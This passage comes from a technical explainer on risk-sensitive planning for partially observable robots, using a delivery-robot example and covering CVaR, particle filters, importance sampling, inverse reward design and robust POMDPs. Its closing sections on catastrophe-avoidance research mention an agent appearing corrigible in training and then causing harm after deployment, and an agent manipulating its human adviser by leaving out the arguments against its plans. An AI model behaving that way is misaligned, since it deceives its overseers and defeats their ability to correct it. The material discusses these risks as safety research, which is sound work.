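(1/λ) ln E[exp(λX)]

where X is the total cost and a larger λ means more caution. With λ at 0.01, Go has a figure of 4.08, so Detour is just better. With λ at 0.1, the figure is 21.4.

For most such utility functions, the agent has to track the accumulated cost along with the hidden state. Bäuerle and Rieder show that the exponential case is much simpler. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the agent can include past costs in the weight it gives each possible state. However, λ depends on the units of cost. Doubling every cost raises Go's figure from 21.4 to about 70, which violates Majumdar and Pavone's axiom that a change of units should only rescale the risk.

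A designer can also set a cost budget and have the agent maximize the probability of staying within it. *Probabilistic Planning with Risk-Sensitive Criterion* (Hou, 2017) treats this as a utility of 1 for any total within the budget and 0 for any total above it. The best action then depends on how much of the budget is left. This suits a robot with a fixed amount of battery power, but it can make the agent reckless about hazards. If the delivery robot's budget is 3, the detour would exceed it, so the robot goes ahead even if it is certain that it is beside the stairs. Going ahead gives it a 50% chance of staying within the budget, and a fall counts as no worse than any other way of exceeding it.

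A pure worst-case rule ignores probability. It compares only the highest possible cost of each action, which is 50 for Go and 4 for Detour. But if the detour has a 0.1% chance of a fall, its worst case is 54, and the robot chooses Go, accepting a 5% chance of a fall to avoid a 0.1% chance. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Hou mentions a milder rule that gives infinitely low utility to any result below a guaranteed minimum and applies an ordinary utility function above it.

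### Plans that stop looking best

A plan that has the best CVaR of the total cost at the start may not look best later. Suppose the delivery robot loses its position on one trip in ten and otherwise delivers at no cost. When it is lost, it assigns the usual probability of 0.1 to being near the stairs, and it can't look to check.

Before the robot sets out, the worst tenth of its possible trips are those on which it gets lost. On those trips, going ahead has an average penalty of 3.4 and the detour has a penalty of 4, so the best plan is to go ahead even when lost. Once the robot is lost, it recalculates using the worst tenth of the outcomes still possible. Going ahead has an average penalty of 27.5 in those outcomes, so the robot takes the detour. It changes its decision even though it has learned only that it is lost, which the plan had already allowed for.

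In the CVaR formula, w is 0 before the trip and 5 after the robot gets lost. A robot that kept w at 0 would stick to its plan.

*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) calls a measure time-consistent if the best plan at the start remains best at every later step, whatever the agent learns. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) gives two remedies for measures that lack this property. The agent can commit to its original plan, or the designer can use a time-consistent measure instead.

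A robot that commits to its original plan keeps the best CVaR as judged from the start, 3.4, but it has to take a risk that it would now reject, like the rover that drives into a tunnel it believes is rocky. A robot that replans at every step will take the detour instead, which gives it a CVaR of 4 as judged from the start.

Iterated CVaR is time-consistent, but *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that it assumes the worst fraction α of transitions occurs at every step. With α at 0.1, three such steps in a row can have a probability of only one in a thousand, so the same α leads to more caution on longer trips.

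Ordinary averages and the pure worst case don't have this problem. Neither does CVaR over the current belief, because it combines future steps by ordinary averaging. It gives Go a figure of 25 whenever the robot is lost, so the robot plans from the start to take the detour and still prefers it when it has to choose.

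## Keeping rare hazards in an approximate belief

The calculations so far have used an exact belief, with a probability for every state. Large problems have too many states for this, so planners usually represent the belief by a few hundred or a few thousand sampled states, called particles. If the robot is near the stairs in 2% of the particles, the belief gives that state a probability of 0.02.

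A particle filter updates this sample after each action and observation, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. The filter moves each particle to a random successor state and weights it by how likely the observation would be there. It then draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights. This step copies particles with large weights several times and may drop those with small weights.

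The planner also samples possible futures. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) describes POMCP, a widely used planner that picks a particle, simulates a sequence of actions and observations from it, and adds up the rewards. It repeats this many times and averages the totals for each action. A hazard that never occurs in the simulations adds nothing to the average, however severe it is.

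### When no sample contains the hazard

Suppose the delivery robot is near the stairs with probability 0.002, so going ahead makes it fall with probability 0.001, and a fall has a severity of 10,000. The expected penalty for falls is 10. The wet floor adds about 1, so Go has an expected penalty of about 11. Detour is better because its expected penalty is only 4.

If the planner simulates Go 500 times, the chance that no simulation ends in a fall is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. In that case, the planner estimates the penalty for falls at 0, and the robot goes ahead. In the other 39% of cases, the estimate is at least 10,000/500 = 20, and the robot takes the detour. The estimate is right on average, but it never equals the correct value of 10, and the robot has to act on a single estimate.

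Raising the severity to a million doesn't help. The true expected penalty becomes 1,000, but the estimate is still 0 in 61% of cases and at least 2,000 in the rest, so the robot goes ahead as often as before. CVaR doesn't help either, because if none of the simulations includes a fall, neither does the worst tenth of them. Running more simulations does help, but the planner needs about 3,000 to include a fall 95% of the time, and ten times as many if falls are ten times rarer.

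A particle filter can also lose a hazard permanently. Suppose 50 of the robot's 500 particles are near the stairs and the sensor reads "far" twice. The filter will keep about six near particles after the first reading and, on average, fewer than one after the second. About half the time it will have none left. No number of "near" readings can then bring the near state back, just as with an initial belief of 0. POMCP can generate new particles, but this helps only if some of them are near the stairs.

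*Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that particle filters are especially likely to lose useful particles when an observation is very informative. Its method moves the particles from the predicted belief to the updated one through a series of intermediate distributions, and it did much better than existing methods on several problems. The resulting particles represent the updated belief more accurately, but even 500 particles drawn independently from the exact belief would miss a hazard state of probability 0.001 about 61% of the time.

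### A higher collision penalty with few samples

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Monte Carlo Real-Time Belief Space Search* (Wolf, 2009) tested whether a higher penalty would make a sampling planner, MC-RTBSS, safer. The planner loses reward for straying from the planned flight path and for near-collisions. Wolf ran it on 76 simulated encounters in which the aircraft would pass close to each other.

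| System | Particles | Near-collision penalty | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36 |
| TCAS | – | – | 1 |
| MC-RTBSS | 100 | 10³ | 34 |
| MC-RTBSS | 100 | 10⁷ | 30 |
| MC-RTBSS | 100 | 10¹⁵ | 29 |
| MC-RTBSS | 10 | 10¹⁵ | 31 |
| MC-RTBSS | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 28 |

Raising the penalty above 10¹⁵ made no further difference. TCAS strayed about twice as far from the planned path as MC-RTBSS did, but with a penalty that large, it would still have scored far better on the planner's reward function.

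Wolf attributes the remaining near-collisions to the planner having too few samples to predict them. In a separate test, two aircraft were due to pass 900 feet apart, with a small chance that the other aircraft would turn and cause a near-collision. The planner did nothing with 10 particles, but with 3,000 it began to climb six seconds before the aircraft were closest.

A shortage of particles probably isn't the whole explanation, because increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 prevented only one more near-collision. The planner also chose a manoeuvre only once every five seconds, looked just three decisions ahead, and could discard a manoeuvre based on ten samples. Simulating three observations after each action instead of one reduced near-collisions from 34 to 29, the same reduction as raising the penalty from 10³ to 10¹⁵.

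### Sampling in proportion to severity

Thrun, Langford and Verma, in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, give the example of a Space Shuttle engine failure, which is so unlikely that an ordinary filter may have no particles for it, even though missing it could end the mission. Their filter samples each state in proportion to its probability multiplied by a risk factor r(s), which measures how damaging it would be to lose track of that state.

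This takes two changes to an ordinary particle filter. The filter draws its initial particles in proportion to r(s)b(s) instead of b(s). At each update, it also multiplies each particle's weight by r(new state)/r(old state). Dividing by the old factor stops the risk factors from building up over time.

To calculate r(s), Thrun and colleagues solve an MDP in which the agent either is tracking its state well and takes the best action, or has lost track of it and takes some mixture of random actions and the worst possible one. The risk factor is the difference in expected future cost between the two cases. The filter therefore concentrates its particles where a mistake would greatly increase that cost, and needs few where any action would do.

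The researchers tested the risk-sensitive filter with data from a robot in a home for elderly people, where it had to keep out of parts of a crowded dining room. The robot had to work out its position after suddenly being put in an unknown place. A simple planner that acted on the most likely position broke the safety limits 96 times on average with an ordinary filter and 57 times with the risk-sensitive one. In a second test, on simulated faults in a rover's wheels, the ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, while the risk-sensitive filter made almost none with 1,000. The second result depended on a cost function that the researchers had tuned by hand.

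*A Bayesian Approach to Low-Thrust Maneuvering Spacecraft Tracking* (2024) uses a related filter to follow spacecraft that make unlikely manoeuvres. The filter also samples from a different distribution, but one chosen to make the estimate more accurate when a manoeuvre occurs.

### Correcting for the extra samples

Risk-sensitive sampling deliberately produces more particles in dangerous states than the belief warrants. A planner that averaged penalties over these particles without a correction would count severity twice, once in the number of particles and again in the penalty. For example, if the delivery robot's planner made half of its 500 simulations end in a fall, it would estimate the expected penalty for falls at about 5,000 instead of 10.

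Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each sample by its natural probability divided by the probability with which the planner sampled it. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*. A simulated fall has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so it adds 10,000 × 0.002 = 20 to the total. About half the simulations contain a fall, so the average is about 10. The typical error is about 0.45, compared with 14 for ordinary sampling.

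For a fixed set of penalties, the most accurate method is to sample each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its penalty. If only falls carried a penalty, every simulation would end in a fall and the estimate would be exactly 10. But the planner also needs simulations that cover deliveries and wet floors, so it can't use them all on falls.

Kochenderfer and colleagues used importance sampling in their 2010 report to estimate the probability that two aircraft would come into conflict. They shifted the simulated random changes in vertical speed towards values that would bring the aircraft together, then weighted each simulated path by how likely it would have been without the shift. When the probability of conflict is about 0.001, an estimate from 1,000 paths simulated without the shift has a standard error about as large as the probability itself. Importance sampling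 converged much faster.

Of the four ways tested for choosing the shift, the most reliable used a simple formula for the probability of conflict. The formula was inaccurate when an aircraft was responding to an alert, but it was good enough for choosing where to sample, and the weights corrected the remaining error. A designer may therefore need only a rough idea of where the hazards are.

### Importance sampling inside a planner

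Luo and colleagues added importance sampling to a planner called DESPOT, which samples a few hundred scenarios and looks for a plan that does well across them. Each scenario is a starting state plus a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event. Their version, IS-DESPOT, samples important scenarios more often and weights them to correct for the oversampling.

A planner doesn't know the exact cost of a state in advance, because the cost depends on what happens next. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, the most accurate estimate comes from sampling each state in proportion to

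b(s) × √(mean² + variance)

where the mean and variance are those of the total reward from that state.

A version of the tiger problem shows why the variance matters. The tiger is behind the right-hand door with probability 0.01, but opening that door when it is there incurs a penalty of 10,000. Luo and colleagues estimated the mean and variance of the reward from simulations of ordinary DESPOT. The mean in the rare state was only −66, because the agent seldom opened the right-hand door when the tiger was there. Using the mean alone would give that state 13% of the samples. Including the standard deviation, which was about 750, raises its share to 60%.

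IS-DESPOT was close to the best possible result with 32 samples, while ordinary DESPOT did worse even with 500. To see why, suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left once. The probability that it is on the right falls to about 0.0018, but opening the right-hand door would still lose about 8 on average. A set of 500 ordinary samples has a 41% chance of leaving out the state with the tiger on the right, in which case opening that door appears to gain 10.

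The table gives average rewards for four of the tasks. These figures are for a version of IS-DESPOT that rescales the weights to add up to 1. Rescaling introduces a small bias but often reduces the overall error.

| Task | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger with a rare, large penalty | −5.60 | −2.20 | 3.75 |
| Avoiding a moving obstacle | −4.19 | −1.05 | −0.44 |
| Finding landmines | −17.11 | −11.09 | −3.69 |
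| Collecting rocks | 15.32 | 18.37 | 18.68 |

The rock-collecting task has no rare disasters, so importance sampling made little difference. The landmine task has about 10⁴⁹ states, so the method can work on very large problems.

Luo and colleagues also tested a self-driving vehicle among pedestrians. In 15,000 simulated drives with each planner, IS-DESPOT had a collision rate nearly four times lower, and its journeys took about as long. Raising the collision penalty barely reduced collisions, as one would expect from the calculation for the delivery robot.

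In a staged test on the real vehicle, a pedestrian walked towards one destination and then suddenly turned towards another. Ordinary DESPOT had almost no samples of the turn, so the vehicle accelerated and then needed an emergency stop. With IS-DESPOT, the vehicle held its speed and slowed down in time.

For the vehicle, the researchers studied earlier near-collisions and chose to oversample pedestrians changing direction, pedestrians walking straight into the vehicle, and braking that failed several steps in a row. In a Pac-Man task, however, their hand-made sampling distribution did no better than ordinary DESPOT, while one learned from 50,000 simulations did somewhat better.

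Those simulations use ordinary sampling, though, so they can miss the rare hazards that the planner needs to learn to oversample. If a hazard occurs in one simulation in a million, there is a 95% chance that none of the 50,000 will contain it, and the planner will not learn to oversample it. A designer who already has a list of hazards can add the missing ones by hand.

Too much oversampling can also make the estimate less accurate. The error bound that Luo and colleagues prove grows with the largest possible weight, and a scenario's weight is the product of its weights at each step. If the planner halves the probability of ordinary events at each of ten steps, an uneventful scenario has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a few such scenarios can dominate the estimate. If it reduces their probability by only 10% at each step, the weight is about 2.9.

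### Calculating part of the risk exactly

Some hazards don't need to be sampled. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (Lee, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that samples only part of the state and stores an exact probability distribution for the rest inside each particle. In a search-and-rescue task, the planner samples the robot's position but stores, for each door, the probability that a victim is behind it, and averages the reward over those probabilities. With the same amount of computation, it earned more reward than planners that sampled the whole state, using far fewer particles.

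The delivery robot could do the same by storing the probability of near as a number. It would then calculate 0.002 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 10 directly and could not miss the fall. This works only for parts of the state whose probabilities the planner can update with a formula. For continuous quantities, Lee and colleagues average over selected points, so they could still miss a very narrow hazard that lies between those points.

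Mazzi and colleagues add a shield to POMCP that blocks actions above a chosen level of risk. An expert writes a rule such as "move fast only if the path is probably clear", and a program sets the exact thresholds from the planner's past decisions. In one rule, for a robot with a limited battery, the chance of reaching the next charging station is calculated directly from the belief about the battery level. The rule therefore doesn't depend on how many simulations ended with a flat battery.

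In a rock-collecting task, the shield stopped the robot from collecting rocks that it wasn't at least 80% sure were valuable. With 2,048 particles, the shield raised the average reward from 8.83 to 10.25. Doubling the particles without a shield had about the same effect but took much longer. However, the shield gets its probabilities from the planner's particles, so if none of them contains a hazard, it will calculate a risk of zero.

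### How the fault shows in tests

A designer can look for missing hazards by repeating the same decision with different random seeds, the numbers that start the random sampling. With 500 simulations, the delivery robot above goes ahead with about 61% of seeds and takes the detour with the rest. With 5,000, it goes ahead with only about 4%. If a bad decision becomes rarer as the number of samples rises, too few samples probably caused it. In the rock-collecting task, Mazzi and colleagues counted how often POMCP without a shield collected a rock too soon:

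| Particles | Rocks collected too soon |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 237 |
| 4,096 | 135 |
| 8,192 | 35 |
| 16,384 | 15 |
| 32,768 | 0 |

A decision that changes with the random seed isn't always a fault. Wolf's planner sometimes climbed and sometimes descended in the same encounter, but the two aircraft were at the same altitude and either manoeuvre would have worked. The designer should check how much worse one choice is than the other, using many more samples than the agent can use in operation.

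Agreement between random seeds does not show that the planner has considered every hazard. Suppose a fall has a probability of one in 100,000 and a severity of a million, so its expected penalty is 10. A planner that runs 500 simulations will miss the fall 99.5% of the time, and ten runs with different seeds will all miss it about 95% of the time. A better test for a known hazard is to add it to the sample by hand, with its correct weight, and see whether the agent chooses a different action.

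## When the hazard list or the model is wrong

So far the robot has had a complete list of hazards and the right probabilities. In practice, a designer may leave a hazard off the list or get a probability wrong. Some hazards are also so serious that the robot can't learn about them by trial and error.

### A hazard missing from the list

Suppose the designer wrote and tested the delivery robot's reward in a building with one floor. The hazard list includes wet floors but not falls, because the building had no stairs. In a building with stairs, Go has an expected penalty of 0.9 and Detour a penalty of 4, so the robot chooses Go and falls on 5% of its trips. A fall adds nothing to the recorded penalty, so the designer can't find this mistake in the reward log, and someone has to see the robot fall or find it afterward.

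*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as its definition. In the paper's example, an engineer expects her robot to meet only dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. After deployment, the robot comes across lava, which the reward doesn't penalize, and drives into it.

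Their method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote and w a guess at the weights she intended. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ lists the average amount of each feature, such as time on grass or number of falls, that results from following the written reward in her environment. The product w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is what she really wanted. A larger β means she is better at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so the behaviour supports w only if it scores well under w compared with the behaviour the other rewards would produce.

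In the building without stairs, the robot chooses Go when the written severity of a wet floor is 5, but it would also choose Go for any other severity below 20. Suppose β is 1, the robot always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and half of the possible rewards lead to Go and half to Detour. If the intended severity is w, the designer writes a reward that leads to Go with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.2w − 4)). This is 95% for an intended severity of 5, 88% for 10, 50% for 20 and 2% for 40. The robot therefore has good evidence against an intended severity of 40 but almost none for choosing between 5 and 10.

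No behaviour leads to a fall in that building, so the severity of a fall drops out of the formula. Every severity fits the written reward equally well, so the reward leaves the robot's uncertainty about falls unchanged.

Calculating Z(w) exactly is impractical because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate Z(w) from a sample of rewards or treat the behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, so they can use existing methods for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

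### Planning with an unknown penalty

A robot that averages over its uncertainty about the reward may still fall. Suppose it thinks a fall is equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or +100. The average is 0, so it goes ahead as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible reward weights and choose the path whose worst-case value across the sample is highest. With these three values, Go is worth −5.9 in the worst case and Detour −4, so the robot takes the detour.

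The worst case depends on the reference point the designer measures rewards from. If rewards are measured relative to Detour, Go is 1.9 worse in its worst case, and the robot takes the detour. If they are measured relative to Go, Detour is 8.1 worse in its worst case, where falling is worth +100, and the robot goes ahead. Ordinary averaging avoids this problem because changing the reference point shifts the average value of every action equally. Of the three reference points the researchers tried, the average behaviour in the training environment worked best, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

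They also compared choosing the worst weights once for the whole path with choosing them separately at each step. Choosing separately is more cautious, but it was much more reliable in their tests. With separate choices, one sampled set of weights that penalizes lava is enough to keep the robot out of it. With one choice for the whole path, a single set has to penalize every kind of terrain at once.

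The main experiment used grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the simpler versions, the robot had either a feature for each kind of terrain or two sensors whose readings matched in training but differed on lava. In the harder versions, it saw only 50 numbers for each cell and had no lava detector. The designer's reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and a program learned to predict these values from examples of target, dirt and grass cells.

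Even without a lava detector, robots using inverse reward design entered lava in fewer runs than robots that took the written reward literally. Avoiding lava was much harder for both when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot planning this way would also avoid a giant pot of gold if its designer had never mentioned gold. The delivery robot might similarly refuse to cross a new carpet. The method also needs some sign that the terrain is unfamiliar. If stairs looked like ordinary floor to the robot's sensors, the method would not make it avoid them.

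### Asking the designer

A robot that can't tell whether something new is dangerous could ask its designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer chooses between a few possible rewards, selected to make her answer as informative as possible. In the paper's example, Alice tests a program that buys flights and adjusts its reward until it picks the right flight. She would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to include this because the program never picks one in the test. With the new method, she chooses between two rewards, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so the program learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

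In tests with simulated designers, asking as few as five questions about small sets of randomly chosen rewards gave better results on new problems than the original method. But Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer a weight for a feature, such as lava, that is absent from the training environment.

The designer therefore has to see other environments. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan), the robot looks for environments where its current reward may fail and shows them to the designer during development. In an autonomous driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. A designer who saw a simulated building with stairs would probably add the missing penalty straight away. But the simulator can only produce stairs if somebody has thought to include them.

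Designers can also repair the reward after seeing how the agent behaves. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on the written reward and ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the reward, and the process repeats. The correction mostly lowers rewards that were too high rather than raising others, so the method suits a reward that lacks a needed penalty.

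One of the four test problems, setting pandemic rules, had a missing penalty of this kind. The reward left out the political downsides of lockdowns, so the agent kept strict lockdowns even when few people were infected. In every problem, the repair method matched or beat all the alternatives, including learning a reward entirely from preferences. However, the preference comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward, and in an insulin-dosing problem the repaired reward led to worse results when training continued for longer.

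The repair method can correct the delivery robot's reward only after somebody has seen a fall and preferred the detour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains an agent against the set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. This could cover a penalty the designer forgot, but only if training includes situations where the penalty matters.

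### Wrong probabilities

Now suppose the list is complete and gives a fall a severity of 100, but the robot believes it is near the stairs with probability 0.05 when the true probability is 0.1.

| Probability of near | Go | Look once, then Go on "far" and Detour on "near" | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1.98 | −2.45 | −4 |
| 0.05 | −3.45 | −2.67 | −4 |
| 0.1 | −5.90 | −3.03 | −4 |

If the robot can't look, it chooses Go because it expects −3.45 from Go and −4 from the detour. At the true probability, Go is worth −5.9, so the robot loses 1.9 per trip and falls on 5% of its trips instead of the 2.5% it expects. A robot that makes the opposite mistake, believing the probability is 0.1 when it is 0.05, takes the detour and loses only 0.55 per trip.

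An error matters only if it moves the robot's belief across a threshold, here the break-even belief of 6.1%. A robot that believes the probability of a hazard is 30% when it should believe 60% takes the detour either way. Being able to look first also reduces the effect of errors near the threshold, because looking first is the best plan at both 5% and 10%.

The designer can discover the error without waiting for falls. With a value of 0.05, the robot's model predicts that the first look will read "near" on 14% of trips, but the true rate is 18%. Over 1,000 trips, that is about 180 "near" readings instead of 140, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

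The extra readings could also come from a sensor that gives false alarms on 14% of trips far from the stairs instead of 10%. Taking two readings per trip helps separate these explanations. Both readings will be "near" on about 9% of trips if the stairs are nearby more often than the robot believed, but on only about 6% if the sensor gives more false alarms.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

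If the designer can't find the right probabilities, she can specify a range for each. A robust POMDP contains a set M of possible models instead of one, and the planner chooses the policy with the best value under the worst of them:

max over π of min over m in M of V_m(π)

V_m(π) is the expected total reward of policy π if model m is correct. Suppose the probability of being near the stairs is between 0.02 and 0.1. If the robot can't look, Go is worth −5.9 in the worst case and Detour is worth −4, so it takes the detour. If the true probability is 0.02, the detour loses 2.02 per trip compared with Go. If the robot can look, it looks first and loses only about 0.47.

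A wider range makes the robot more cautious. If the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, looking first is worth −9.6 in the worst case, so the robot takes the detour without looking. A planner may also assume that every uncertain probability takes its worst value at once. Suppose Go could cause a fall near the stairs with probability 0.3 to 0.7 and a slide elsewhere with probability 0.1 to 0.3. With the belief in near still between 0.02 and 0.1, the worst-case value of Go drops from −5.9 to −8.35, although all three probabilities are unlikely to be at their worst together.

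If the designer can say how likely each model is, she may not need a robust POMDP. When 0.02 and 0.1 are equally likely, the robot's belief in near for a single trip is their average, 0.06, which is just low enough for it to go ahead. Worst-case planning makes more sense when nobody can give those probabilities, or when a severe loss under one plausible model would be unacceptable. Unlike CVaR, worst-case planning doesn't rely on a single model's probabilities.

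*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for solving robust POMDPs. One method, by Galesloot and colleagues, repeatedly finds a pessimistic model for the current policy and then computes a new policy for that model. It limits the policies' memory, which makes the problem easier to solve.

Designers also have to decide whether the worst model can change during a trip. In a "sticky" model, the error is fixed, as when a camera is slightly out of alignment. In a "non-sticky" model, the error can depend on what has already happened, as long as it stays within the designer's limits. For example, glare might make a second wrong reading more likely after the first. Non-sticky models allow every error that sticky ones do and more, so their worst case is at least as bad.

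### How much sensor error a plan can tolerate

Kraske and colleagues also consider the opposite problem, in which the designer already has a policy and wants to know how wrong the sensor model can be before the policy's value falls below a chosen minimum.

The delivery robot's plan to look once is worth −9.6 + 7.3q if the sensor is right with probability q. At the expected accuracy of 0.9, this is −3.03. It falls to −4, the value of the detour, when q is about 0.77, so the plan is better than the detour as long as accuracy is less than about 13 percentage points below what was expected. If the designer wants to keep the probability of a fall at or below 1%, the sensor has to be right at least 80% of the time, which allows a drop of only 10 points.

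Larger problems don't have such a simple formula. Kraske and colleagues instead search for the largest sensor error at which the policy's worst-case value is still acceptable. Their algorithm checks that value for one size of error, then tries a larger error if the value is acceptable and a smaller one if it isn't. This works because allowing a larger error can't improve the worst case. The algorithm has handled problems with tens of thousands of states. The time needed for the analysis grows only polynomially with the size of the problem when errors are non-sticky, but it can grow exponentially when they are sticky.

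They suggest this kind of check for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, because its policy comes from QMDP and an approximate sensor model. But the analysis covers only sensor errors, so it wouldn't help a designer who had underestimated how often Go leads to a fall.

### Catastrophes that must not happen even once

A designer can correct the robot's probabilities after watching a thousand trips, unless even one accident would be unacceptable. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Paul Christiano (2019) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. One example is a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

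He assumes that during training the designer has an "oracle", such as a person, who can judge whether a record of observations and actions is catastrophic. The record can be invented, so training can start before the agent has done anything in the real world. The designer doesn't need a complete list of hazards, because the oracle only has to recognise a catastrophe when shown one. But the agent can't consult the oracle while acting, and a single real catastrophe counts as failure.

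Before each real episode, the training program searches for a situation in which the agent would cause a catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds the situation to the training data and searches again, and the agent acts only when the search finds nothing. A complete search would take exponential time, so Christiano suggests training a second agent to play the part of the environment and try to cause catastrophes. He doesn't think this can work on its own, because the second agent may miss a weakness that later shows up in a real episode.

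In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes a later project in which researchers chose a catastrophe that people could recognise easily. Their program reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth. The researchers treated adding an injury that wasn't already in the story as a catastrophe, and used adversarial training to try to prevent it.

Christiano also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. In a comment on his post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only by results, there may be no safe policy. If every fall is a catastrophe, the delivery robot's only safe policy is to take the detour, as with a shield.

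Another commenter replied that Christiano had dealt with this by counting a record as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible. Shah answered that the method then prevents only catastrophes the agent could have foreseen, and that the post should specify what the oracle needs to judge this. Going ahead after a "far" reading has about a 0.6% chance of a fall. To judge whether that is a bad decision, the oracle needs a limit on risk or a severity for falls, which the designer still has to choose.

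Shah also doubted that agents need special training to avoid catastrophes. He thought a "corrigible" agent, which accepts correction from people, would know enough to avoid catastrophes. Wei Dai replied that without such training, an agent might look corrigible during training and then do something harmful after deployment. Shah agreed that this made sense.

The oracle may also fail to recognise a catastrophe. Christiano writes that a powerful AI system could take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a person. He suggests that the oracle should be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent in training. The method depends on the team meeting that standard, which is hard to check.

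### Learning from an adviser

Kosoy's *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* uses delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), in which the agent hands control to an adviser when it isn't sure an action is safe and learns from what the adviser does. For the delivery robot, the adviser could be a caretaker who steers it past the stairs.

An earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, assumes that the adviser never takes an action that loses value in the long run, and acknowledges that this is unrealistic for people. If a disaster is already approaching, every delay adds risk, so the adviser would have to know the best way to stop it, and there would be little need for the agent.

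Kosoy's later version weakens this assumption. It divides states into "safe" ones, where the threat is over; "dangerous" ones, where it is still approaching; and "corrupt" ones, which the agent has to avoid. In safe states, the adviser still has to avoid long-term losses. In dangerous states, the adviser can make some mistakes and take a long time, but must have at least a fixed small probability of taking the best action.

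The agent starts with a finite list of possible models of the world. It picks one at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that model for a while, delegating whenever an action might be unsafe. It then updates its probabilities and discards models that have become very unlikely. Kosoy proves that the agent's shortfall from the best possible result is at most proportional to

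max(δ/α, 1) × (τα)^(1/4) + τδ

Here δ is roughly the chance of disaster at each step in a dangerous state, τ is the average time a good policy needs to end the danger, and α is 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor.

In one example, the agent has to enter a code of n binary digits to prevent a disaster. The disaster has about a 1/n⁵ chance of happening at each step, and confirming a wrong code causes it immediately. The adviser enters digits at random, usually deletes a wrong code, and sometimes confirms the right one. Working alone, the adviser needs about 2ⁿ steps and almost certainly fails when n is large. The agent has a fixed number of possible codes to try, and it can learn from the adviser's response to each.

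For long codes, the agent's chance of disaster falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4). This bound shrinks very slowly. If its constant factor is 1, it reaches 1% only for codes of 100 million digits. The theorem shows that an agent can prevent a disaster that its adviser couldn't, but it doesn't give a useful safety figure for a system of realistic size.

Critics have also objected that an adviser who acts sensibly alone may not do so after an AI system has changed the situation, for example by starting to build a nuclear reactor that the adviser doesn't understand. Kosoy replied that the adviser could keep a diary of the reasons for each decision. The agent would then have to explain its own plans in diary entries that the adviser could have written. Kosoy accepted that this isn't enough to prevent manipulation, because the agent could write down every argument for a plan and leave out those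 against it.

Another objection is that the agent's list must include the right possibilities from the start. If the adviser doesn't realise that a complicated device is dangerous and the agent's models don't include the danger, delegation may not stop the agent from building it. One critic asked whether the method was any safer than having a person review every action. Kosoy answered that the current version was roughly a more efficient way to do that, with a very cautious reviewer.
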